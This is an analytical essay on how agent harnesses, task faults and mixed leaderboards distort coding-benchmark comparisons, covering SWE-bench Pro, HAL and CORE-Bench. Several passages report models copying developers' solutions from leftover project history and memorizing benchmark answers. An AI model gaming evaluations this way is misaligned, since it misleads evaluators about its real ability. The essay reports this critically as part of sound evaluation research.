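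Some scores come from a testing organisation that runs many models in a harness it chooses and publishes a leaderboard. SWE-bench's developers run one that uses the same system prompt for every model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, considers this important for a fair comparison but points out that it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

Other scores come from companies that run their new models with their own harnesses, prompts and limits, then publish the results beside their rivals' scores in launch tables. Aggregator sites copy these results into rankings. The companies may also use different tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, since some tasks do not run reliably on every company's systems.

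### Epoch AI's harness figures and Grok 4

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 points (55 of the 500 tasks), and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15 points (75 tasks). Epoch AI's newsletter gives both figures without the harnesses' names or the underlying scores, and refers readers to a longer review of the benchmark. Each figure is the largest gap found for that model, so it probably owes something to luck, but both gaps are too big for luck to be the main cause.

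Epoch AI's own harness is a simple loop. The model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It has a shell and two tools for editing files, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks, cuts off network access and deletes any project history from after the issue, which contains the developers' solution. A run ends after 2 million uncached or 20 million cached tokens, limits that models rarely reach. In February 2026 Epoch AI added runs in Claude Code and Codex. Comparing harnesses this way measures their effect much better than comparing two organisations' scores, because one tester controls the tasks and the computers.

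Even this default harness differs slightly between models, because newer OpenAI models get OpenAI's latest versions of the patch and shell tools. Epoch AI also upgraded the harness, the test environments and the token limits in February, and scores rose so much that its default graph now leaves out the older results.

Epoch AI warns against customising the harness further for each model, partly because this risks "hill-climbing", where repeated adjustments fit the harness to the benchmark's tasks. These adjustments can be hard to distinguish from ones that would help with any code. For example, Epoch AI tells every model in its general prompt not to modify the tests. Without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the benchmark grades it with the original tests. Such a failure would have little to do with the model's programming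 ability.

The gap for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, is about as large as Kimi's but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 58.6% on Verified in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, and 72–75% in xAI's own harness. They attribute the whole 14–16 point difference to the harness and credit the figures to reports from Anthropic and Vals AI, a company that tests models. But the higher score is xAI's own. The company had an obvious interest in a high score and may also have used different tasks, limits or settings. To isolate the harness effect, one tester would have to run Grok 4 in both harnesses under the same conditions.

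### Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% and 55.4%

On Scale's Pro leaderboard, six models score within 4.9 points of one another, from GPT-5.2 Codex at 41.0% to Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9%. Scale Labs gives each score a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so the order within this group is mostly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compare this range with the 9.5-point difference between Opus 4.5's scores in Scale's harness (45.9%) and in Claude Code (55.4%). They conclude that the harness matters about twice as much here as the choice of model.

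This conclusion depends heavily on which models Zhang and colleagues compare. Scale's full leaderboard runs from 1.5% to 61.5%, so the choice of model matters far more if weak models are included. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, which makes sense for someone choosing among the best ones, but selecting models with similar scores guarantees a small range.

The 55.4% is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Quesma (2026) marks the same figure as self-reported in a chart. Two other testers got lower scores for Opus 4.5. Augment Code, which makes a competing harness called Auggie, reports its tests in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reports its tests in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It used Terminus-2,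 a simple harness that gives the model only a command line.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score on Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Anthropic's own set-up | 51.6% | Anthropic, cited by CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Quesma, as self-reported |

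Claude Code appears twice, with scores almost 6 points apart for the same model. Different versions of Claude Code, different limits or different rules about access to the project's history could all have contributed. Augment Code, which reported the lower score, competes with Claude Code and benefits if Claude Code scores badly, but the score is close to the one Anthropic published for the model. Using the lower score reduces the harness effect from 9.5 points to 3.9, which is less than the range of scores across the six models. Every other score in the table is higher than Scale's, so Opus 4.5 probably scores lower in Scale's harness than it would in others. The difference could be anywhere from about 4 points to about 10.

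Scale's leaderboard also mixes harnesses and limits. Scale Labs states in footnotes that the top five models ran in mini-swe-agent, and that some models were limited to 50 turns and had a cost cap, while the rest had 250 turns and no cap. The six models in the 4.9-point range all ran in the older harness, so comparing them is reasonable. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.1%, is just above Opus 4.5 and ran in mini-swe-agent, so that comparison crosses harnesses. Such settings may have a large effect. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first results and now has 41.8% on the same leaderboard. Scale does not explain the rise, but looser limits and a higher reasoning setting are plausible causes.

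### How a mixed table reverses an order

GPT-5.2 Codex scored 41.0% in Scale's harness. OpenAI reported 56.4% in its own, according to Morph. Anyone who compares this model with Opus 4.5 can therefore choose between two published scores for each:

| | GPT-5.2 Codex in Scale's harness (41.0%) | GPT-5.2 Codex in OpenAI's harness (56.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Scale's harness (45.9%) | Opus by 4.9 | GPT by 10.5 |
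| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code (55.4%) | Opus by 14.4 | GPT by 1.0 |

A launch table that takes one model's score from Scale and the other's from its maker can show either model more than 10 points ahead, depending on which score comes from which source. Morph rightly advises readers not to compare companies' own scores with Scale's. Comparing the companies' scores with each other doesn't show which model is better either, because each company uses a different harness, although Morph says those scores are comparable.

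Quesma's April 2026 chart shows such a reversal. It ranks "agents" and "models" in one list, where Claude Code with Opus 4.5 is seventh at 55.4% and Opus 4.6 is tenth at 53.4%. A reader could conclude that Anthropic's newer model is worse. When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5.

Using a shared harness does not guarantee a stable order. Three sources compare GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public Pro tasks:

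| Source and harness | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs, mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 |
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 |
| Each company's own score | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 |

Scale and CAIS each ran both models in one simple harness that relies on shell commands, but got opposite results. Both leads are larger than chance would usually produce on 731 tasks. CAIS's limit of 100 minutes per task may have hurt GPT-5.4, which ran at its highest reasoning setting. CAIS also stopped agents from looking up the developers' solution in the project's history. If anything, this should have lowered Opus's score. Morph reports that an audit by the company Datacurve caught Opus 4.6 copying solutions this way but did not catch GPT-5.4 doing so.

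Part of the explanation is probably that each model suits a different harness (the interaction term γ in the formula). CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, where it scored 54.7%, about 4 points higher than in Terminus-2 but 3 points below OpenAI's own figure. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6, however, is lower than the one CAIS got in a bare harness, so a company's own score isn't always the highest available.

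### Where the WarpGrep claim comes from

Zhang and colleagues also report that on Pro, adding one search tool, WarpGrep, reverses the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5, an open model from a Chinese company. They cite Morph's leaderboard for this result and present the reversal as evidence that harness changes can alter rankings.

Morph makes and sells WarpGrep, so it has a direct financial interest in the result. In *SWE-bench Pro*, Morph offers the tool to developers as an API and software component, claiming that it "makes small open-source models beat frontier ones". Morph goes further in its advertising for version 2, claiming that WarpGrep lifts every major coding model to first place on Pro. When Zhang and colleagues present the reversal, they name Morph as the source but do not mention that it makes the tool.

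Morph labels the numbers as internal runs from March 2026 on the 731 public tasks, separate from Scale's leaderboard, and reports that WarpGrep added 2.1–2.2 points to every model it tested. The result may well be correct, and a tool that finds relevant code faster could easily help an agent. But the research paper that cites the result adds no independent evidence, because it repeats the figures from Morph's own runs.

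Zhang and colleagues also took the 45.9% and 41.0% scores and the WarpGrep gains from Morph. The two scores match Scale's own leaderboard, so Morph copied them accurately. The WarpGrep gains have no comparable original to check against.

Even if the gains are exactly right, they don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that WarpGrep makes the interaction between model and harness visible. A gain of 2.2 points is 16 tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Opus solves 400 tasks without WarpGrep and MiniMax solves 390. With WarpGrep, Opus solves 416 and MiniMax 406, so Opus leads by 10 tasks in both harnesses. MiniMax leads, by 406 to 400, only in a between-harness comparison where it has WarpGrep and Opus doesn't.

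In the formula, almost equal gains for every model mean that β, the harness's general effect, changed and γ hardly did. Adding WarpGrep to both models could reverse their order only if they had been within about one task of each other. The gains are also oddly similar, because even if only 5% of tasks had a different outcome on a rerun, chance alone would typically move each model's gain by about 0.8 points. Morph may have averaged several runs, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

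Adding WarpGrep also adds a second trained model, which takes over part of the work. Morph's documentation describes a subagent that takes a question in plain language, searches the code over several turns in its own context window, and returns only the relevant lines. Morph trained it for this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues list WarpGrep among changes where the model stays fixed and only the infrastructure changes, but that description fits only the main model.

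A convincing test of the reversal would need someone other than Morph to run both models with and without WarpGrep, several times each.

### Faulty tasks and what they do to harness comparisons

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, which means the models had seen them in training.

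The faulty tasks in that audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Yet results from Vals AI, which has since archived its Verified leaderboard, imply that Claude Opus 5 solved about 97% of all tasks. Later models may be better at guessing what the tests require, but some have probably memorized the answers.

OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used software to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete solution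 passes. Some instructions also point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI had a stake in this too, because its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro in Morph's list, against 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the hired engineers found more faults than OpenAI's own agents did. A May audit by Datacurve, which was promoting its own benchmark, also found that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones.

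Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro by then. It had found models copying solutions from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In September, Scale released a second version, in which agents work offline on 642 validated public tasks. That is only 89 fewer than in the original, so Scale presumably either repaired many of the tasks that OpenAI considered broken or disagreed that they were broken. Morph rightly warns that scores on the two versions are different measurements.

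Broken tasks would matter little in a harness comparison if their faults affected every harness equally. A task that no agent can pass only makes differences look smaller. If 20% of tasks are impossible, a harness that raises the pass rate on the others by 10 points raises the overall pass rate by 8.

But many faults favour some harnesses over others. On the `get_annotation` task, the agent can look up the required name only if the harness leaves the project's later history on disk. Morph describes a report by a GitHub user who found that Opus 4.6 in mini-swe-agent exploited the history in 21% of 100 Pro tasks before the harness's maintainers fixed the problem in March. When tests check too little, a harness that makes the agent verify its work carefully doesn't score higher for it, because an incomplete solution would have passed anyway.

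The number of broken tasks is large compared with the effects people are trying to measure. OpenAI's figure of 30% comes to about 219 broken tasks. The 9.5-point rise for Opus 4.5 is 69 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of the six models is 35, and the gain from WarpGrep is about 16. If one harness passed 10% more of the broken tasks than another, it would gain 22 tasks, or 3 points, without being any better on the sound ones. Testers could check for this by recalculating each harness effect using only the tasks that reviewers judged sound.

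## Princeton's agent leaderboard and the CORE-Bench result

Many SWE-bench comparisons are unreliable because different testers produced the scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) avoids this problem by having one team, led from Princeton University, test many models on many benchmarks. The team sells neither models nor harnesses. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 scored little more than half as high in one of the team's harnesses as it did in Claude Code.

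### How HAL runs its tests

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000.

All the benchmarks share one evaluation harness, which can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, logs every call to a model and adds up the cost. An agent harness needs only a short Python function to connect to it. The team can therefore swap agent harnesses while keeping the tasks, machines and grading the same.

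For most benchmarks, the team used agent harnesses that other researchers had written for that type of task. It also wrote a general harness, HAL Generalist, which uses the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. On each of two benchmarks, the team tested 12 model settings with both HAL Generalist and a specialised harness. The specialised harness scored higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons but usually cost more.

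Such comparisons were rare before HAL. Kapoor and colleagues used nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone else had run four or more of their models in the same harness. This is partly because HAL hosts the official leaderboard for two of the other seven.

Agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 scored 42% for $171 in SeeAct, a harness that works from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577 in another harness, Browser-Use. Which model scores higher also depends on the harness. GPT-5 leads by 42% to 37% in SeeAct, while Sonnet 4 leads by 40% to 32% in Browser-Use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote either harness, as was also the case in the reversal between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

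Most HAL scores come from a single run, because Kapoor and colleagues could not afford repeats. The model may also change without notice. Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs before and after the switch tested different models.

### Gaps of 34 points on 50 coding tasks

HAL's coding test, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, is a random selection of 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models are from 2025.

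| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61% (two runs) | 42% | 19 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | 48 |

Each task is worth 2 points. If the tasks count as a random sample, the difference between two scores near the middle of the scale has a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 points. The harness effect for Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be from about 16 to 52 points. This margin is probably somewhat too wide, because both harnesses were tested on the same tasks, but chance is clearly a large factor. Opus 4.1 scored 54% in one SWE-Agent run and 68% in the other.

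Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in each harness. But GPT-5 in SWE-Agent scores 12 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 in HAL Generalist, so comparing the two models across harnesses can reverse their order.

Opus 4.1 leads o4-mini by 7 points in SWE-Agent and by 36 in HAL Generalist, so HAL Generalist suits o4-mini much worse than it suits Opus. The most extreme case is OpenAI's o3, which solved 23 tasks in SWE-Agent and none in HAL Generalist, where its run cost $586. Its failure in HAL Generalist more likely came from a tool or format it could not use than from a lack of programming ability, although HAL's leaderboard does not include an explanation.

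Zhang and colleagues cite three of these gaps and describe them as much larger than the differences between models in either harness. That is roughly true of the three models they name, but not of the full leaderboard. Scores in HAL Generalist range from 0% to 46%. Scores in SWE-Agent range from 24% to 72%, excluding DeepSeek R1, which scored 0% in a run that cost only $4 and probably malfunctioned.

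### What went wrong with the GAIA comparison

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reasoning and tool use. HAL uses 165 of them. On HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page, the two highest scores for Claude Opus 4 are 64.9% and 57.6%. The two runs used different harnesses, but only the higher-scoring run used High reasoning, so the gap of about 7 points can't be attributed to the harness alone.

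HAL's pages for individual models and harnesses make it possible to match the settings:

| Model | HF Open Deep Research | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, High | missing | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, High | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, High | 25.5% | 68.5% |

HF Open Deep Research is a harness for web research. *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)* reports that the model without High reasoning scores 27 points higher in this harness than in HAL Generalist. The 64.9% and 57.6% scores instead suggest that HAL Generalist is better for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* reports that HAL Generalist is better by 43 points for Opus 4.1 with High reasoning. With 165 questions, the margin of error on a difference is about 10 points, so chance could explain a gap of 7 points but not gaps of 27 or 43.

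These figures are still hard to trust as measurements of the harness. High reasoning appears to raise Opus 4 from 30.3% to 64.9% in HAL Generalist, although Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not raise accuracy in 21 of their 36 comparisons. In HF Open Deep Research, Opus 4.1 scores 28.5% without High reasoning, about half the score of the model it replaced. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as the harness's code or the service that supplied the model. Kapoor and colleagues left HAL Generalist's GAIA results out of their main analysis because they had not run all the models.

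### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and has to install the software the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures. Scores move in steps of 2.22 points, which implies 45 tasks.

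The researchers who made CORE-Bench also wrote a harness for it, CORE-Agent, with prompts about reproducing papers. They built it on smolagents, an open-source library that made it easy to swap models. In late November 2025, HAL published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that the model did far better in a harness based on Claude Code. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes both the model and Claude Code, though the team does not mention his employer in its account. The team spent three days checking his results, and the leaderboard marks them as reproduced.

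In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team compares four models in the two harnesses, with the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the run cost $87 instead of $169. The other models gained less, and Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks. With 45 tasks and one run each, the margin of error on a change is around 20 percentage points, so only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly more than chance. The two Sonnet scores in CORE-Agent come from runs with High reasoning, while the leaderboard does not specify a reasoning setting for Claude Code.

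The older Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 9 points in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 leads by almost 36 points in Claude Code.

### How much came from the grading

Carlini also found faults in the grading. CORE-Bench accepted any answer within a range calculated from three runs of each paper's code. When all three results were identical, the range was a single value, and the grader rejected a correct answer that differed in a distant decimal place. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one reasonable answer.

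The team regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and removed another because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. These corrections raised the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 77.8% (35 of 45 tasks) to 95.5% (42 of 44). The counts do not quite match, since the number of correct tasks rose by seven, but eight were regraded as correct.

Of the rise from 42.2% to 95.5%, about 36 points came with the change of harness and 18 with the corrections. Only the 36-point gain is a comparison between the harnesses, because the leaderboard shows no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run. If all eight regraded tasks had also been marked correct for that run, it would have scored 27 of 44, or 61%.

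Even the 36 points may be slightly off, because the grading faults may not have affected both harnesses equally. When the benchmark was created, the best agent scored around 20%, and few agents got far enough to expose the faults. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often solved a task by a correct but unexpected method, which the grader marked as wrong. A weaker agent would lose fewer points this way.

The team declared the benchmark solved because the agent now failed only two tasks. The team had planned to open a private set of different papers once an agent passed 80%, and did so after this result. The original score of 77.8% was just below that threshold, so the declaration depended on the corrections as well as the harness. Reproducing papers in general may still be harder, since CORE-Bench excludes code that takes 45 minutes or more to run and its questions cover only some of each paper's results.

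### Two explanations for the jump

The HAL team is unsure why Claude Code helped so much. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. It also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Another HAL score counts somewhat against the second explanation. HAL Generalist does not have CORE-Agent's special instructions, so Opus 4.5 should do better there if those instructions were the main problem. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports a score of 33.3%, 9 points lower than in CORE-Agent. However, the team built both harnesses on smolagents, and something the harnesses share could be holding the model back.

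The tuning explanation fits the large gains of the two 4.5 models, but not the gain of the older Sonnet 4, unless that gain was luck. If the explanation is right, models from other companies should gain less from Claude Code. HAL has no data to check this, because its Claude Code page lists only the four Anthropic models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.0% in CORE-Agent, solving one task fewer than Opus 4.5, but these data don't show how it would have scored in Claude Code. Separating the two explanations requires controlled tests of native harnesses with models from several companies.

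### Understating a model without wanting to

The HAL team had no apparent reason to want a low score for Opus 4.5. A team might prefer its benchmark to stay difficult, but this one published the correction within days and declared its own benchmark solved. Kapoor and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave the team free credits to test OpenAI's models, but nothing suggests that this affected Claude's scores.

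The understatement has a more ordinary explanation. The authors wrote CORE-Agent when models were much weaker, then kept using it so that scores would stay comparable. They assumed that any capable model would work about equally well in it. But a harness can become less suitable as models change, even if its code stays the same, and newer models will then look weaker on the leaderboard than they are.

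Kapoor and colleagues had earlier used a language model to search the logs for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a missing file or a software package that would not import. On CORE-Bench, the model found such obstacles in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. These runs predate Opus 4.5, and the team could not tell how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the obstacles.

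A benchmark author's harness can also inflate scores. For TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, HAL's team first used the official harness, which shows the model a few worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs, the team discovered that some of these examples came from the test and discarded all results from that harness.

Independence from model makers therefore removes one motive for bias, but it does not make a harness suit every model. Independent testers can also lack the knowledge they need, because a company's own staff know best how to get good results from its model. Carlini's work corrected the scores of Anthropic's models, while competitors' models kept their scores from the older harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that HAL also ran OpenAI's models through an older interface than the one OpenAI recommends. If that lowered the models' scores, their scores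 on HAL are still too low.

After the correction, the leaderboard shows Opus 4.5 at 78% and Gemini 3 Pro at 40%, although the two were one task apart when they shared a harness. The 78% is a better estimate of what Opus 4.5 can do, but the shared-harness scores compare the two models better than the 38-point gap does. The HAL team is now considering harnesses that suit particular models. If it adopts them, it should keep publishing scores from a shared harness too, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

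## A three-by-three experiment that separates model from harness

The tables for Astra and HAL lack scores needed to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Zhang and colleagues published a small experiment in May 2026 with no such gaps, running three models in each of three harnesses on the same coding tasks. They use the results, along with the public leaderboards discussed earlier, to argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

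### Nine scores

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with roughly the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the full set. Each model attempted all 100 tasks twice in each harness, with at most 50 steps per task. The 1,800 attempts cost $216.

The harnesses are the three from the first section, which Zhang and colleagues call minimal, improved and full. They differed in memory, tools, retries and how they handled mistakes. The minimal harness passed on raw error messages, the other two reported errors in a fixed format, and the full harness also checked the agent's work after every step.

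These are the pass rates, in percent, averaged over the two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Every model scores higher with each step from the minimal harness to the full one. The full harness adds 13 points over the minimal one for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other models, while the best and worst models within any one harness differ by at most 5 points.

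The logs show possible reasons for this. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else in the project. The improved harness kept their work more narrowly focused and their edits smaller. The checks in the full harness caught false signs of progress, such as a test command that had run no tests.

### Splitting the variance

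Zhang and colleagues summarise the table with variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit is squared percentage points. GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its three scores lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that, which gives a harness variance of 29.6. The other two models have harness variances of 12.2 and 13.7, and the mean of the three is 18.48. The same calculation down the columns gives a model variance for each harness, with a mean of 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the paper's headline ratio of 7.8.

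Neither figure measures one cause alone. In the formula from the first section, differences across harnesses come from both β (harness) and γ (interaction), and differences within one harness come from both α (model) and γ. Wang and colleagues prove that in a complete grid both averages contain the whole of the interaction. Here the parts are:

average harness variance = 16.7 (harness) + 1.8 (interaction) = 18.5

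average model variance = 0.6 (model) + 1.8 (interaction) = 2.4

The effect of the harness on its own is therefore about 30 times that of the model, much more than the published ratio suggests. Zhang and colleagues state their thesis as a formula that compares the harness and interaction together against the model alone, which gives 33 to 1. These larger ratios deserve little weight, because the divisor is close to zero and a small change in one model's score would change them a lot.

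The shared term also makes ratios near 1 hard to interpret. A ratio of 1.1 could mean that harness and model matter about equally and rarely interact, or that both have small effects and nearly everything depends on the pairing. A developer choosing a harness would want to know which is true, so the separate effects are more useful than the ratio.

### Six reversals out of nine

Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses make nine comparisons, and in six of them the leader changes:

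| Pair of models | Minimal | Improved | Full | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | GPT by 2.5 | GPT by 2.0 | GLM by 2.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | GPT by 3.0 | Kimi by 0.5 | GPT by 3.0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | GLM by 0.5 | Kimi by 2.5 | GLM by 5.0 | 2 |

Six reversals is the most a three-by-three table can produce. For each pair of models, at most one harness can give a different order from the other two, and that one difference counts as two reversals. The six reversals therefore come from three differences, one of which rests on a lead of half a point.

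Chance easily produces such counts. If the three models were identical and luck alone set their order in each harness, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur 47% of the time. The count is therefore evidence that the harness changes which model is better only if the models' leads in those reversals are larger than chance would produce.

To judge that, we need to know how often outcomes differ between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically had different outcomes on 13% of them. If two equally good models disagree on 13 tasks out of 100, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √13, or 3.6 points. Running each model a second time and averaging reduces this to 2.5 points if the disagreements are pure luck. It doesn't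 help if each model is consistently better at different tasks, because then the luck is in which tasks the testers picked. The 95% margin of error on a gap between two models is therefore about 5 to 7 points, and probably more, since different models should disagree more often than a model disagrees with itself.

None of the nine gaps between models exceeds 5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish how any two models rank in any harness. With 13% of outcomes changing at random, three identical models would show an average model variance of about 2.2, close to the published figure of 2.37. All three models gained 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness, which exceeds the margin. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these harnesses differ, but hardly any evidence that they change the models' ranking.

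The two runs in each of the nine cells agree oddly closely, differing by one task at most. If even 10% of outcomes changed on a rerun, the chance of such close agreement in every cell would be below one in a thousand. Liu and Han cite work by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran one unchanged set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores that spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points. The close agreement may have arisen because the services that supplied the models were unusually consistent. Zhang and colleagues describe the pairs as "final runs". If there were earlier runs, their scores would help to explain the agreement.

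A later paper, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that the ranking of models can change between harnesses. It tested five models in four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the harness OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a much leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, so even this reversal isn't certain. But the gap between the models shifted by 24 tasks, which luck is unlikely to explain. Part of the reason seems to be that PI's shell has no default timeout. GPT usually set its own time limits, while some agents in PI waited for commands that never finished.

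### Similar models and dissimilar harnesses

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they scored nearly the same on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They built the three harnesses to differ in memory, error handling and checking. Similar models keep the model variance small, as with the six models on SWE-bench Pro, and dissimilar harnesses make the harness variance large. The 7.8 is therefore due in large part to these choices.

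The ratio depends heavily on which harnesses and models are included. Without the minimal harness, it falls from 7.8 to 3.3. If we add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average of the others in every harness, it drops to about 0.2, even though the harnesses are unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues can reply that the thesis covers only models of similar ability, but this restriction makes the thesis hard to refute. They say it would fail if an experiment with comparable models found more model variance than harness variance, but a large model variance is a sign that the models weren't comparable. They concede that "comparable" has no firm definition, that the leaderboards used to judge it also depend on harnesses, and that the harness variance depends on which harnesses one samples. They don't claim that 7.8 is universal.

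The three harnesses may also not resemble the ones people use. Liu and Han ran Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent as their developers ship them. The last gives the model a single shell tool and doesn't manage the context, so it is about as simple as Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness. On 445 tasks from the same benchmark, its average score over four models was within 0.2 points of Claude Code's, with a 90% interval for the difference from about 1 point below to 1 point above. A simple harness can evidently do well on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness was probably weak because of particular choices, such as its raw error messages and lack of retries, or because of how it coped with a limit of 50 steps.

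### Other experiments

Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report this ratio for their complete grids. For other complete grids, it can be calculated from the published scores.

| Experiment | Models | Harnesses | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |
| the same, without the minimal harness | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, memory tasks | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |
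| the same, three of the models | 3 | 5 | 1.45 |
| Wang and colleagues, calculation tasks | 5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.12 |
| the same, without the two weakest models | 3 | 4 | 0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues' result is an outlier. In most of the other grids, changing the model affects pass rates more than changing the harness does. Excluding weak models raises the ratio of the harness's effect to the model's, as the thesis predicts, but the ratio is still below 1 among the three strongest models on Terminal-Bench 4.

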